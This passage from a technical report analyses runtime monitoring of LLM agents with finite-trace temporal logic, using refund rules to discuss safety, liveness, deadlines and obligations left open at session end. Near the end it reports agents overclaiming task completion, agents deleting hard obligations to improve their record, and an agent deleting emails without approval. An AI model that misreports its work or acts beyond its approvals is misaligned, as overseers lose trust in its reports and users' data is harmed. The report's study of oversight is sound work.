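T3 stops directly after the refund, so it violates R3 with X. But neither T3 nor any shorter prefix of it is bad, because the agent could continue with a log entry. R3 with X is therefore not a safety property on finite traces. It isn't a liveness property either, since *refund*, *confirm* is a bad prefix. Geatti and colleagues use this form of rule, G(p → X q), to show that a safety formula of LTL may not be one under LTLf. T3 complies with R3 if the rule uses Xw instead, and the agent can then break it only by following a refund with anything other than a log entry. Every violation then has a bad prefix, so R3 with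 Xw is a safety property.

The two versions are related by the decomposition theorem:

G(refund → X log) ≡ G(refund → Xw log) ∧ G(refund → F log)

The first part is a safety rule, which the agent can break only by taking a wrong action. The second is a liveness rule, which it can break only by stopping too early.

A formula can also gain a status by moving to finite traces. G(refund → F(confirm ∨ last)) is equivalent to R2 on infinite traces, where *last* never holds, so it is not a safety property there. On finite traces it is true of every session, which makes it a safety property, though a useless one. Liveness can be lost as well. G X true, for instance, is a liveness property on infinite traces but not on finite ones. (Geatti and colleagues illustrate this case with G((last ∧ q) → F(last ∧ ¬q)), which they take to be unsatisfiable. In fact it holds on every trace whose last step lacks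 q, and it is a liveness property.)

Requiring every non-empty prefix of the trace to satisfy an LTLf formula also yields a safety property. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) uses this method and cites a proof that this method can express every safety property of LTL. R1 and the lenient R3 keep their meaning because they are already prefix-closed. R2 and the strict R3 become bans on refunds because any prefix that ends with a refund fails them.

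The same difficulty arises if a session can end at any moment, for instance in a crash. Geatti and colleagues examine systems in which every prefix of a possible run is also a possible run. Such a system satisfies an LTLf formula only if its runs never leave the accepting states of the formula's automaton. A refund takes the automaton for R2 into a non-accepting state, so an agent whose session might crash after any action can guarantee R2 only by never paying a refund.

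### Deadlines

R2 gives the agent until the end of the session to confirm a refund. A company may prefer a deadline, such as a confirmation within two steps:

G(refund → X(confirm ∨ X confirm))

A deadline of k steps needs k nested next operators. R3 is the case k = 1, with a log entry in place of the confirmation. The strict version uses X throughout, and the lenient version uses Xw. On T2, where one step has passed since the refund, the strict version is currently violated and the lenient version is currently satisfied. If the next action is again not a confirmation, both are permanently violated. The strict version is neither a safety nor a liveness property for any k, while the lenient version is a safety property. The strict version is equivalent to the conjunction of the lenient version and R2.

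Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that bounded response has many characteristics of safety, although unbounded response is a classic liveness property. This is because time keeps moving, so an unmet deadline is certain to pass. Henzinger therefore defined safety and liveness relative to the progress of time. A finite session, however, may end before either the response or the deadline, and the strict version of the rule then fails without a bad prefix.

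Some specifiers write deadlines in past-time LTL, whose operators look only backwards. *SoK* gives the example "a drift alarm fires within k steps". A refund rule of this kind would forbid any step at which a refund happened k steps ago and no confirmation has come since. If the session ends fewer than k steps after the refund, no step breaks the rule, so this form is lenient without Xw. A specifier who also wants to catch refunds left unconfirmed at the end of the session has to add R2.

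With a deadline, a monitor can report a final violation during the session. In a session that lasts for days, a person could then contact the customer well before R2 had failed. But someone must choose k. With k = 2, an agent that first looks up the customer's preferred language and then confirms on the third step breaks the rule, even if the customer would not have noticed the delay. The monitor also needs more states. Two are enough for R2, while a deadline needs k + 2: one for no pending confirmation, k for the time since the oldest unconfirmed refund, and one for a violation.

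Steps are also a poor measure of time, since one tool call may take a second and another an hour. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a framework for supervising agents. ContrAgent has a predicate for the time elapsed since an event, but this is a software addition outside the paper's formal model. The framework evaluates its predicates when an event arrives, so a ten-minute deadline could pass unnoticed while the agent waits for a slow tool. A timer that adds its own steps to the trace would solve this.

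### What the agent may and must do

A monitor's verdict is about what has already happened, but bad prefixes also provide information about the next action. Let φ be the conjunction of all the rules, and let u be a prefix that is not yet bad for φ.

- The agent *may* perform an action a after u if u followed by a is not a bad prefix.
- The agent *must* perform a now if it may perform a and every other action would create a bad prefix.

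Both definitions are about choosing between actions, but an agent can also stop. It may stop after u if u satisfies φ. These definitions give the following results for R1, R2 and R3 with X.

| Prefix | May do next | Must do now | May stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| no steps yet | anything except refund | nothing in particular | yes |
| approve | anything | nothing in particular | yes |
| approve, refund (T3) | log | log | no |
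| approve, refund, log (T2) | anything | nothing in particular | no |
| approve, refund, log, confirm (T1) | anything | nothing in particular | yes |

R1 and R3 restrict the agent's next action. R2 alone only determines when the agent may stop. If the company replaces R2 with the two-step deadline, the agent must confirm after T2. With a one-step deadline, the agent is never allowed to pay a refund, because R3 and the deadline would require different actions at the same step.

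An agent that has stayed within the rules always has a compliant option. Since its trace so far, u, is not bad, some finite continuation makes the whole trace satisfy φ. If that continuation is empty, the agent may stop. Otherwise, it may perform the continuation's first action.

The definitions need to be applied to all the rules together. After T2, for instance, R2 and the freeze rule each allow the agent to freeze the account, but their conjunction does not.

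An agent satisfies a safety rule if it always chooses a permitted action. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this idea to gates, which check a proposed tool call before it runs. Such a gate refuses exactly the calls that would create a bad prefix. (Ray uses "good prefix" more broadly than this report does, for any prefix that is not bad.) Choosing only permitted actions is not enough for R2, because an agent could keep writing permitted log entries and never confirm. Zhu and De Giacomo (2022), in *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Strategies for LTLf Specifications*, note that earlier results on strategies that keep as many choices open as possible were developed for safety and do not apply to LTLf in general. They show that such strategies still exist for LTLf and take little more computation than a single strategy.

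"May" in this sense is much weaker than ordinary permission. It means only that no rule forbids the action, so an agent may do anything its specifier forgot to mention. In ordinary life, permission often comes from someone with the authority to grant it, and it can also bind others. If a manager tells the agent that it may refund up to $100 without asking, nobody should block a $50 refund for lack of approval. An LTLf formula cannot state that the agent has this option, because it describes one trace at a time. The trace of a session without refunds is the same whether the agent chose not to pay one or could not.

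Under these definitions, a prefix is not bad as long as some continuation complies, even if that continuation depends on an approval that the manager will never give. Xiao and colleagues address part of this problem by separating the propositions that the agent controls from those that its environment controls, such as tool results and granted permissions. Each of their contracts pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds.

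Finally, the definitions give no guidance once the agent has permanently violated a rule. After T4, every continuation violates R1, so the definitions permit no action and treat reporting the mistake as no better than paying a second unapproved refund. People usually think that someone who has broken a rule still has duties, including a duty to limit the damage. A specifier can approximate this by dropping the broken rule from φ and adding a rule for what must follow a violation.

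### Common rules for agents

*Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025), a benchmark for tool-calling agents, mentions three kinds of requirement that LTL can express: ordering constraints, eventual task completion and persistent security conditions. Xiao and colleagues give more specific examples: a refund requires an earlier policy check, nobody may change a customer's file after a money-laundering check, and an agent may make at most two transfers. For each rule, they constructed a trace in which every call would be legitimate in some other context. Their monitor caught all the violations, while a guard that checks one call at a time could catch none.

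Their fourth example shows how easily a formula can miss its target. The rule is that an agent that has read untrusted content needs a new confirmation before it sends anything. The formula they print is an ordinary precondition involving two tools, with no term for the reading. It forbids sending before the first confirmation even if the agent has read nothing suspicious, and it allows sending after untrusted content if a confirmation came earlier. The following formula matches the description better:

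G(read → (¬send W reconfirm))

In one of Ray's examples, an assistant must send nothing further after the user revokes access. If the user can restore access later, the rule should be G(revoke → (¬send W grant)), because G(revoke → G ¬send) would keep the ban in place even after the user restores access.

Quotas are easiest to state with a counter that ordinary software maintains. LTLf can express a limit of two refunds without a counter, as ¬F(refund ∧ X F(refund ∧ X F refund)), but the formula grows with the limit. Ray's example of a quota caps the total sent to each recipient per day, which requires a separate counter for every recipient and day. According to *SoK*, past-time LTL with yes-or-no propositions cannot compute a rate, such as the share of false alarms over a rolling window, so rules that limit a rate fit better in a language with arithmetic.

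The table treats each rule alone and assumes that any action remains possible. Other rules or a step limit can make a violation certain earlier.

| Rule | Formula | Class on finite traces | When a violation becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition: no refund before approval | ¬refund W approve | safety | at the unapproved refund |
| Prohibition after revocation: send nothing once the user revokes access | G(revoke → G ¬send) | safety | at the first message after the revocation |
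| Quota: at most two refunds | G(number of refunds ≤ 2) | safety | at the third refund |
| Follow-up: confirm every refund | G(refund → F confirm) | liveness | at the end of the session |
| Deadline, lenient: confirm within two steps unless the session ends first | G(refund → Xw(confirm ∨ Xw confirm)) | safety | at the second step after the refund |
| Deadline, strict: confirm within two steps | G(refund → X(confirm ∨ X confirm)) | neither | at the second step after the refund, or at the end of the session if that comes first |
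| Task completion: resolve the customer's request | F resolved | liveness and co-safety | at the end of the session |

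## Which rules can be monitored at all?

A violation of a follow-up rule such as R2 (every refund is eventually confirmed) becomes certain only when the session ends. If the agent is a service that never stops, a monitor that reports only final verdicts could check R2 forever without reporting anything. Monitorability is meant to exclude such rules, but the term has several definitions, and R2 is monitorable under only some of them.

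### Ugly prefixes

Pnueli and Zaks introduced the notion in 2006, and they defined it for one prefix at a time. A rule is monitorable after a prefix u if some finite continuation v makes uv a good or a bad prefix, so that a final verdict is still possible. Bauer and colleagues call u *ugly* if it has no such continuation. They call a rule monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes at all:

for every finite prefix u, there is a finite continuation v such that uv is good or bad.

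Traces are infinite here, and the verdicts are those of LTL3 (true, false or inconclusive).

For R2, every prefix is ugly. Whatever the agent has done so far, endless confirmations would satisfy the rule and endless refunds would violate it, so no prefix is good or bad, and none can be extended to one that is. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) give this proof for requests and acknowledgements in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* and conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for such a rule. Their conclusion is right for LTL3 but too strong for monitors that also give provisional verdicts.

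Rules like this are common. Bauer and colleagues built LTL3 monitors for 97 formulas from a collection of specifications used in real system designs. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state and could only output "inconclusive". The other 54 had no ugly prefixes.

Every safety property is monitorable. Bollig (2026) gives a short proof in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*. For any prefix u, either every infinite continuation satisfies the rule, in which case u is good, or some continuation violates it. Because the rule is a safety property, the violating trace has a bad prefix, so following that trace far enough beyond u leads to a bad prefix. The same proof with "good" and "bad" swapped works for co-safety properties such as F approve, where every satisfying trace has a good prefix.

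Some monitorable rules are neither. Suppose the company accepts approval after the fact, so that a trace with a refund needs an approval at some point, before or after it:

F refund → F approve

An approval can follow any prefix and makes the formula permanently true, so no prefix is ugly. The rule isn't a safety property, because an agent that pays a refund and then writes log entries forever violates it without ever producing a bad prefix. It isn't a co-safety property either, because an agent that writes log entries forever from the start satisfies it without ever producing a good prefix.

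The monitor outputs "inconclusive" forever for both of these agents, although only one complies. Bauer and colleagues use another formula to point out this difference from safety properties. If a monitor for a safety property never outputs "false", the infinite trace complies. For other monitorable rules, a trace that never gets a final verdict may or may not comply. Monitorability ensures that a final verdict always remains possible, but the agent may never do what would produce it.

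### Weak monitorability

R1 ∧ R2 (no refund before approval, and every refund eventually confirmed) is monitorable at the start because an unapproved refund would make it false, and the monitor can report that violation. Once the agent has obtained approval, R1 is permanently true and only R2 remains. The one-step prefix *approve* is therefore ugly, meaning that the monitor can't reach a verdict however the run continues.

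A rule is *weakly monitorable* if at least one prefix gives a final verdict. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) traces both monitorability and weak monitorability to Pnueli and Zaks, who defined when a rule is monitorable after a given prefix. A rule is monitorable if this holds after every prefix, and weakly monitorable if it holds after some prefix. Most later papers credit Pnueli and Zaks with the "every" version, but Aceto and colleagues think they meant "some", because Pnueli and Zaks called a rule non-monitorable only if there was no prefix after which it was monitorable.

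Whether a formula is monitorable can depend on the prefix seen so far. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) gives the example X p ∨ GF p. After any single step, this formula is monitorable, since p at the next step would make it true. If p is false at that next step, only GF p is left, and the longer prefix is ugly.

Weakly monitorable rules also combine badly. If two rules are monitorable in the sense of Bauer and colleagues, so is their conjunction, because one can extend any prefix until one rule has a final verdict and then extend it further until the other has one too. Amjad and colleagues show that this fails for weak monitorability. Adapted to the refund agent, their counterexample consists of these two rules:

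X approve ∨ GF log  and  X ¬approve ∨ GF log

Each can become true at the second step. Their conjunction is equivalent to GF log, which never gets a final verdict.

Developers usually discard rules that have ugly prefixes. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, propose monitoring them for as long as a verdict is possible. Their method approximates a rule with two properties. The *safety completion* is the strictest safety property that follows from the rule, and it has the same bad prefixes. The *co-safety completion* is the most lenient co-safety property that implies the rule, and it has the same good prefixes.

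The safety completion of R1 ∧ R2 is R1. Its co-safety completion is the formula false, because R1 ∧ R2 has no good prefixes. A combined monitor runs both. Once the agent obtains approval, R1 is permanently true, so the monitor can no longer detect a violation of R1 ∧ R2. Since the co-safety completion is false, it can never return a final "true" either. The monitor can then report that no verdict will ever come, and stop.

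### A monitorable rulebook with an unmonitorable rule

R2 ∧ R3 is monitorable, although R2 alone is not even weakly monitorable. The conjunction is monitorable because, after any prefix, the agent could pay a refund and then send the confirmation without the log entry that R3 requires, which makes the conjunction false. But the monitor can still never report that a refund will stay unconfirmed. A company that tested its whole rulebook at once could therefore get a positive result and not learn that one of its rules cannot be monitored. Testing monitorability is more informative one rule at a time, though a search for conflicts has to consider all the rules together.

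Any rule becomes monitorable if it forbids some event outright, even an event unrelated to its purpose. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) gives an extreme example, a property of texts in a 7-bit character code. A monitor could ignore the text and wait for one particular non-printable character, which would prove a violation, but this small, correct monitor would be almost useless.

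The same paper shows that every monitorable rule has one fixed sequence of steps that forces a final verdict after any prefix. If the monitor has n states, (n − 1)² steps are enough. For R3, *refund* followed by *confirm* is such a sequence. An engineer could append it to any recorded session in a test environment and check that the monitor outputs "false".

### What a monitor can guarantee

Aceto and colleagues arrange the definitions by what a monitor guarantees. In their framework, traces may be finite or infinite. A monitor must base any decision to accept or reject a trace on a finite prefix, and it may never retract that verdict. Each guarantee in the table is stronger than the one above it and available for fewer rules.

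| Guarantee | What the monitor does | A rule with this guarantee and no stronger one |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | never gives a wrong verdict | R2 |
| Informative | is sound and gives a verdict on at least one trace | R1 ∧ R2 |
| Persistently informative | is sound and, after every prefix, can still give a verdict on some continuation | G ¬freeze ∧ F confirm |
| Partially complete | is sound and reports every violation, or is sound and reports every satisfaction | R1 |
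| Complete | is sound and reports every violation and every satisfaction | only rules that all traces satisfy or all violate |

Every rule has a sound monitor, because a monitor that never gives a verdict is never wrong. A rule has an informative monitor exactly when it is weakly monitorable, and a persistently informative one exactly when it has no ugly prefixes. It has a partially complete monitor exactly when it is a safety or co-safety property.

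The rule in the third row requires the agent never to freeze the account and to eventually send a confirmation. Aceto and colleagues use the same formula, with a failure in place of the freeze and a success in place of the confirmation. The agent could break the rule after any prefix by freezing the account, so a verdict always remains possible. But an agent that never does either also violates the rule, and a monitor can't detect that violation from any finite prefix.

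The last row is nearly empty because the empty trace counts as a trace. The empty trace either satisfies or violates a rule, so a complete monitor would have to give its verdict before the first step, and that verdict would hold for every trace. If all traces are infinite, more rules qualify, such as X log, which a monitor can always decide at the second step. Amjad and colleagues call such rules *strongly monitorable* and prove that they are exactly the rules that are both safety and co-safety properties.

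*The Infinite, in Finite Time* also covers what lies between strong monitorability and the absence of ugly prefixes. Combining finitely many safety and co-safety properties with "and" and "or" always gives a monitorable property. The paper constructs monitorable rules that are not such combinations, much as Diekert and colleagues do, by adding an event that decides the rule at once. The proofs have again been checked in Isabelle/HOL, which is welcome because Aceto and colleagues found serious errors in often-cited definitions of monitorability.

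Havelund and Peled classify rules in more detail by treating violations and satisfactions separately. For each, they distinguish whether a finite prefix is always, sometimes or never enough to detect it. In the table, traces are infinite and contain one action per step.

| Rule | Violating traces with a bad prefix | Satisfying traces with a good prefix | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| X log | all | all | yes |
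| R1 | all | some | yes |
| R3 | all | none | yes |
| F approve | none | all | yes |
| F refund → F approve | none | some | yes |
| G ¬freeze ∧ F confirm | some | none | yes |
| R1 ∧ R2 | some | none | only weakly |
| R2 | none | none | no |

The rules G ¬freeze ∧ F confirm and R1 ∧ R2 have the same entries for violations and satisfactions, but only R1 ∧ R2 has ugly prefixes. Amjad and colleagues note that several of Havelund and Peled's classes mix monitorable and unmonitorable rules in this way. The classification shows which final verdicts can occur on some trace, but not whether one is still possible after a given prefix.

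### Four-valued monitorability

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, classify a rule by whether a monitor can still reach only "true", only "false", both or neither. They classify each state of the monitor in the same way. The four values in the title refer to these combinations of final verdicts that may still come, not to the four verdicts from "permanently satisfied" to "permanently violated".

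Chen and colleagues had practical reasons. Developers often write a handler for each verdict, such as code that raises an alarm on "false". A handler for a verdict that can't occur is wasted work, and developers can't tell from the answer "monitorable" alone which handlers they need.

The classification can also expose mistakes in a formula. In their example, a developer puts a G in front of a formula by accident. Doing this to R1 gives

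G(¬refund W approve)

which bans refunds altogether, because the part in brackets is false at any step with a refund. Both formulas are safety properties and therefore monitorable. But R1 can become finally true or finally false, while the version with G can only become false. A specifier who expected an approval to satisfy the rule would notice the difference.

Classifying states can save memory. A company that monitors orders separately needs a copy of the monitor for each one. If the rule is R1 ∧ R2 and the monitor reports only final verdicts, the company can delete an order's copy as soon as someone approves that order, because neither verdict is possible any more.

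### The cost of deciding

If an LTL3 monitor for the rule already exists, it is simple to check whether the rule has an ugly prefix. It has one exactly when the monitor has a reachable state from which no final verdict is reachable. But building the monitor can take doubly exponential space, so researchers have looked for tests that need less space.

For a rule in the form of a Büchi automaton, the problem is PSPACE-complete. For a rule in LTL, the exact cost is unknown. Diekert and colleagues show that the problem is PSPACE-hard and that exponential space is enough to solve it. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) had put it in PSPACE, but the proof relies on checking whether an LTL formula is a liveness property. Diekert and colleagues prove that this check is EXPSPACE-complete, so no method for it can manage with polynomial space. The 2010 result may still be true, but it needs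 another proof. Bollig's notes from 2026 give the same two bounds as Diekert and colleagues. (Camerlo and Dagnino (2026), in *The complexity of being monitorable*, study complexity in a topological sense, which is a separate question from computing cost.)

The gap matters little for short rules. Chen and colleagues implemented their classification in a tool called Monic and ran it on the 97 formulas that Bauer and colleagues had used, plus six of their own. The tool classified them correctly and quickly.

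### Rules with clock time

A company may want a confirmation within ten minutes, however many steps that takes. Nobody had studied monitorability for real-time rules like this until 2025, when two groups published results.

*Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) extends both standard definitions of monitorability, "every prefix" and "some prefix", to traces with timestamps. In this framework, the monitor uses the current time as well as the events so far, so a verdict can change without a new event. One of the paper's rules requires event a within the first 10 time units and forbids event b during the first 20. If the only event is a at time 3, the verdict is inconclusive at time 13 and true at time 22.

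Whether an algorithm can decide if a timed rule is monitorable depends on how the rule is written. Grosen and colleagues use timed automata, which are finite automata with clocks. If the automaton is deterministic, so that each event at a given time allows at most one transition, an algorithm can decide both versions of monitorability. If it is nondeterministic, no algorithm can do so in general. For untimed rules, an algorithm can always decide monitorability, though this can take a lot of computation.

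For deterministic automata, an algorithm can also compute how many events and how much time must pass before a final verdict is possible. Suppose the agent must confirm each refund within ten minutes, and it paid one four minutes ago that it has not yet confirmed. No final verdict is possible for another six minutes. If the agent confirms in time, the monitor still cannot give a final verdict, because a later refund could miss its deadline.

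Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) extend the other group's 2025 work in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*. They use a stricter definition, under which a rule is monitorable only if a monitor can report every violation or every satisfaction. Under this definition, G ¬freeze ∧ F confirm is not monitorable, although it has no ugly prefixes.

Among their results is a test that one can apply by reading the formula. It works for metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time limits to U. The formula must use only U and the ordinary connectives "not" and "and". For every U without a time limit, one counts the negations that enclose it. If the number is odd for all of them, a monitor can report every violation. If it is even for all of them, a monitor can report every satisfaction. In this form, R2 is

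¬(true U (refund ∧ ¬(true U confirm)))

One negation encloses the outer U and two enclose the inner one, so R2 passes neither version of the test. With a ten-minute limit on the confirmation, the rule becomes

¬(true U (refund ∧ ¬(true U≤10 confirm)))

Now only the outer U lacks a time limit, and a single negation encloses it. A monitor can therefore report every violation. The result assumes that time always advances, so the monitor's clock has to keep running while the agent is idle.

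### Two senses of "monitorable" for finite sessions

Winkler and colleagues remark that every LTLf formula is monitorable, whereas some LTL formulas are not. This is consistent with the discussion of R2 above, even though R2 is the same formula in both logics, because LTLf assumes that the session ends.

Bollig's definition shows this because it considers only the continuations that a model of the system allows. If the model allows every continuation, R2 has the ugly prefixes described above. Suppose instead that the agent can always call `done`, and that the model allows only further `done` steps afterwards. Any prefix can then continue with `done`, after which the monitor knows the entire trace and can give a final verdict. This makes R2 and every other LTL formula monitorable. Aceto and colleagues likewise observe that every rule on finite traces is monitorable if the monitor can observe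 the end, and add that the question of monitorability then loses much of its relevance.

The four-valued semantics also gives each prefix of a session exactly one of four verdicts, so there is a verdict before the session ends. That alone is a weak reason to call a rule monitorable, because RV-LTL also gives every LTL formula a verdict on an endless trace. Aceto and colleagues point out that if a definition of monitorability accepts provisional verdicts, every rule counts as monitorable, including rules for which no sound monitor can ever reach a final verdict. In a finite session, however, the latest provisional verdict becomes the correct answer when the session stops.

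The other sense, which is closer to Bauer and colleagues' definition, requires that after every prefix, some finite continuation leads to a *permanent* verdict, one that no further step could change. R2 fails this requirement too. After any prefix, a confirmation in the next step would satisfy the rule and a refund would violate it, so the verdict is never permanent while the session can continue.

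A rule meets this requirement if every reachable state in its coloured automaton can lead to a permanently satisfied or permanently violated state. R1 ∧ R2 fails this test. In its four-state automaton, state A (awaiting approval) can lead to D (permanently violated), but B and C, the states after approval, lead only to themselves and each other. R1 alone passes, as do both versions of R3.

The two senses give an operator different guarantees. Because every LTLf rule has a verdict on every prefix, an auditor can classify every finished session correctly, and an operator can see at any step whether closing the session now would violate the rule. But these verdicts make poor alarms, because R2 is currently violated after every refund, even if the agent confirms it at the next step.

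If a permanent verdict can always still be reached, the operator can let software act on it automatically, because later events can't overturn a report of permanent violation. However, only safety properties guarantee that every violation triggers such a report before the trace ends.

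## What becomes of obligations still open when a session ends?

If a session closes after T2 (approve, refund, log), the current violation of R2 (every refund is eventually confirmed) becomes final. De Giacomo and colleagues send their monitors a special final event to signal the end. This works if someone knows that the session is over and nobody will finish the work elsewhere, but for LLM agents either can be in doubt.

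### Contracts with a separate value for the end

In ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues write each contract's assumption about the environment and the agent's guarantee as LTLf formulas. After each step, the contract has one of three values:

- IDLE, if the assumption is permanently violated;
- FAIL, if the guarantee is permanently violated and the assumption is not;
- ACTIVE, in all other cases.

ACTIVE therefore covers both a contract with nothing pending and one with an unmet obligation. When the session ends, ContrAgent computes a separate end value based only on whether the complete trace satisfies each formula. The end value is IDLE if the trace violates the assumption, FAIL if it satisfies the assumption but violates the guarantee, and ACTIVE if it satisfies both, which means the agent kept the contract.

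The table uses R1, R2 and R3 (with X) as guarantees, with no assumptions about the environment. Each cell gives the value after the last step, followed by the end value.

| Trace | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | ACTIVE, ACTIVE | ACTIVE, ACTIVE | ACTIVE, ACTIVE |
| T2 | ACTIVE, ACTIVE | ACTIVE, FAIL | ACTIVE, ACTIVE |
| T3 | ACTIVE, ACTIVE | ACTIVE, FAIL | ACTIVE, FAIL |
| T4 | FAIL, FAIL | ACTIVE, FAIL | ACTIVE, FAIL |

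On T2, R2 is ACTIVE after all three steps and becomes FAIL only when the session ends. Xiao and colleagues note that every guarantee of the form G(trig → F resp), where *trig* is a trigger and *resp* the required response, needs a check at the end of the session.

They also prove that the two evaluations agree when the complete trace satisfies the assumption and the guarantee is a safety property. In that case, the end value is FAIL exactly when the running value was FAIL after some prefix. A violated safety guarantee has a bad prefix, and the assumption cannot be permanently violated at that point, because the whole trace satisfies it. Conversely, a permanently violated guarantee is still violated at the end. The result applies to R1, which is a safety property. R2 and the strict R3 are not safety properties, and T2 and T3 show how the end and running values can then differ.

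Suppose the contract for R1 assumes that the approval service never goes down, G ¬outage. The agent pays an unapproved refund, and the service fails an hour later. The contract is FAIL after the refund but IDLE from the outage until the session ends. An auditor who reads only the end value would miss the agent's violation, so the first FAIL is worth recording too.

As a session ends, ContrAgent sends the agent a message for each pending guarantee, asking for the missing response. After T2, the message would ask for the confirmation. The agent must still be able to act on this message, so its request to stop and the actual closure have to be separate events. If the agent confirms between them, T2 becomes T1.

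ContrAgent checks each contract separately, so the message may call for an action that another rule forbids. After the trace approve, refund, freeze, it would call for a confirmation, which the freeze rule prohibits. ContrAgent also looks for conflicts before deployment by testing whether some trace satisfies all contracts together. That test would miss this problem because a session without refunds satisfies both rules.

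### When the agent may stop

If the closing call to `done` is itself a step, the condition that an agent may stop only once its trace satisfies every rule can become a rule about that call. De Giacomo and colleagues provide a way to write it in their 2022 article, using what they call metaconstraints, formulas that refer to the verdict on another formula. One of their patterns forbids an action while another rule has a given verdict. Here, it would forbid `done` while R2 is currently violated, which amounts to

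G(refund → (¬done W confirm))

After a refund, the agent may not call `done` until it has confirmed. Unlike R2, this is a safety rule, because an early `done` completes a bad prefix, so a monitor can detect the violation before the session closes. The rule does not replace R2, since an agent that crashes before calling `done` has not broken the new rule.

LTLf can describe the prefixes of its own formulas, although De Giacomo and colleagues state that in general it cannot, and write their metaconstraints in LDLf. The automaton for those prefixes differs from the formula's own automaton only in its accepting states, and changing the accepting states never takes a set of traces outside LTLf. LDLf may still be more convenient.

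An agent's claim that it has finished is weak evidence that it has. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared seven models on 87 tasks that involved using tools and producing files. The models claimed completion more often than they passed the official tests, by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points. The paper's system, SpecHarness, turns the task's instructions into a list of obligations and lets the agent finish only when every mandatory obligation has valid evidence. Requirements that it cannot reliably check remain advisory.

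In SpecHarness, an obligation can also reopen if the agent changes a file after the check, because the earlier result no longer counts. Under R2, however, a confirmation still counts after the agent corrects the refund amount. To require a new confirmation, a specifier could make the correction a second trigger, as in G((refund ∨ correct) → F confirm).

A check for pending work also gives the agent a reason to remove obligations from its list. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for groups of agents. Its system accepts a result only if no relevant work is unresolved. It also requires valid evidence before anyone excludes or replaces an obligation, so agents cannot improve their record by deleting the difficult ones.

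### What counts as an end

The verdict on R2 depends on why the session ended. A trace may be closed, truncated by something outside the agent's control, or continued elsewhere.

| What happens after T2 | Status of the trace | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls `done` | closed | violated |
| The agent refuses to do anything more | closed | violated |
| The agent reaches a step limit it knew about | closed | violated |
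| The agent crashes, or times out unexpectedly | truncated | violated under LTLf, excused in the weak view |
| The customer leaves, and chat is the only channel | closed | violated |
| The customer leaves, but the agent can still send an email | still open | currently violated |
| The software compacts the agent's context | still open | currently violated |
| Another agent takes over, or the case continues in a new session | continued | currently violated until someone confirms |

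Whether a refusal leaves an obligation open depends on when the agent refuses. An agent that declines the refund request at the start leaves nothing open under R2, though it may break a rule that requires it to resolve the request.

Resets in hardware design are a precedent for handling crashes. Eisner and colleagues treat a reset as cutting off the trace and cancelling future obligations, which corresponds to their weak view. They add an operator, trunc_w, to express this. The formula φ trunc_w b holds if φ holds on the whole trace, or if b occurs at some step and the trace before that step satisfies φ in the weak view. R2 trunc_w crash is therefore true if the agent crashes after T2. R1 trunc_w crash is still false if the agent crashes after T4, because the unapproved refund came before the crash.

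Applied to a whole rule, the operator excuses too much if the agent restarts within the same trace, since nothing after the crash can make the formula false. It is better to apply it to each obligation:

G(refund → (F confirm trunc_w crash)) ≡ G(refund → F(confirm ∨ crash))

The two sides are equivalent because F confirm holds weakly on every finite stretch of a trace. A crash now excuses only refunds paid before it, and refunds paid after the restart need their own confirmation. A program other than the agent has to record the crash.

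A crash can also destroy part of the log. *Temporal reasoning on incomplete paths* (Fisman and Kugler, 2018) studies temporal logic on traces with missing segments. For R2, a confirmation after the gap covers every earlier refund, including any in the gap. If no confirmation follows the gap, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent confirmed an earlier refund during the gap.

A session continues through context compaction, in which the software replaces the history with a summary when the model's context window fills up. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information left out of the summary no longer reaches the model in later steps. A monitor outside the model keeps its state, so R2 remains currently violated, but the agent's context may no longer show that it owes a confirmation.

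Research has looked more at how compaction affects rules than at how it affects pending obligations. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real user-agent sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times more often than specifications of what to build. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that at most 28.6% of the constraints in a set from real coding work survived compaction. In one of its examples, the summary omitted a constraint on cleaning up an inbox, and the agent deleted ten emails without approval.

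*Governance Decay* (2026) proposes pinning constraints so that compaction cannot remove them. Pending obligations could be pinned too, using a list from the monitor. The monitor should read the full event log, because a summary that omitted the refund would make R2 appear satisfied.

The weak view can determine whether the agent was at fault, but either way the customer has still not heard about the refund. A company can respond in several ways.

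| Response | Effect on the missing confirmation | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | the log records a violation, and the rule demands nothing further | a reliable signal that the session is over |
| Carry over | the next session starts with the confirmation pending | a next session, and a record that reaches it |
| Set a deadline | the rule fails at a fixed time, whether or not a session is running | a clock outside the agent |
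| Compensate | a different action becomes due | further steps after the violation |
| Cancel | the obligation ends without a violation | a release by someone entitled to give one |

### Carrying an obligation over

Suppose the customer returns the day after T2, and the agent's only action in the new session is to confirm the refund. Judged separately, the first session violates R2 and the second satisfies it. Joined, they form T1, which satisfies R2. If the agent only writes a log entry in the second session, that session still satisfies R2 by itself because it contains no refund, and the monitor no longer tracks the unconfirmed refund from the first. R1 has the opposite problem. If an approval comes one day and the refund the next, the joined sessions satisfy R1, but the second session alone violates it.

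The next session's monitor can start from the formula that progression produces. After T2, that formula is F confirm ∧ R2, and the joined trace satisfies R2 if and only if the new session satisfies it. A monitor that uses the automaton for R1 ∧ R2 can instead start in state C (approved, confirmation pending). Starting again in state A would lose both the approval and the obligation.

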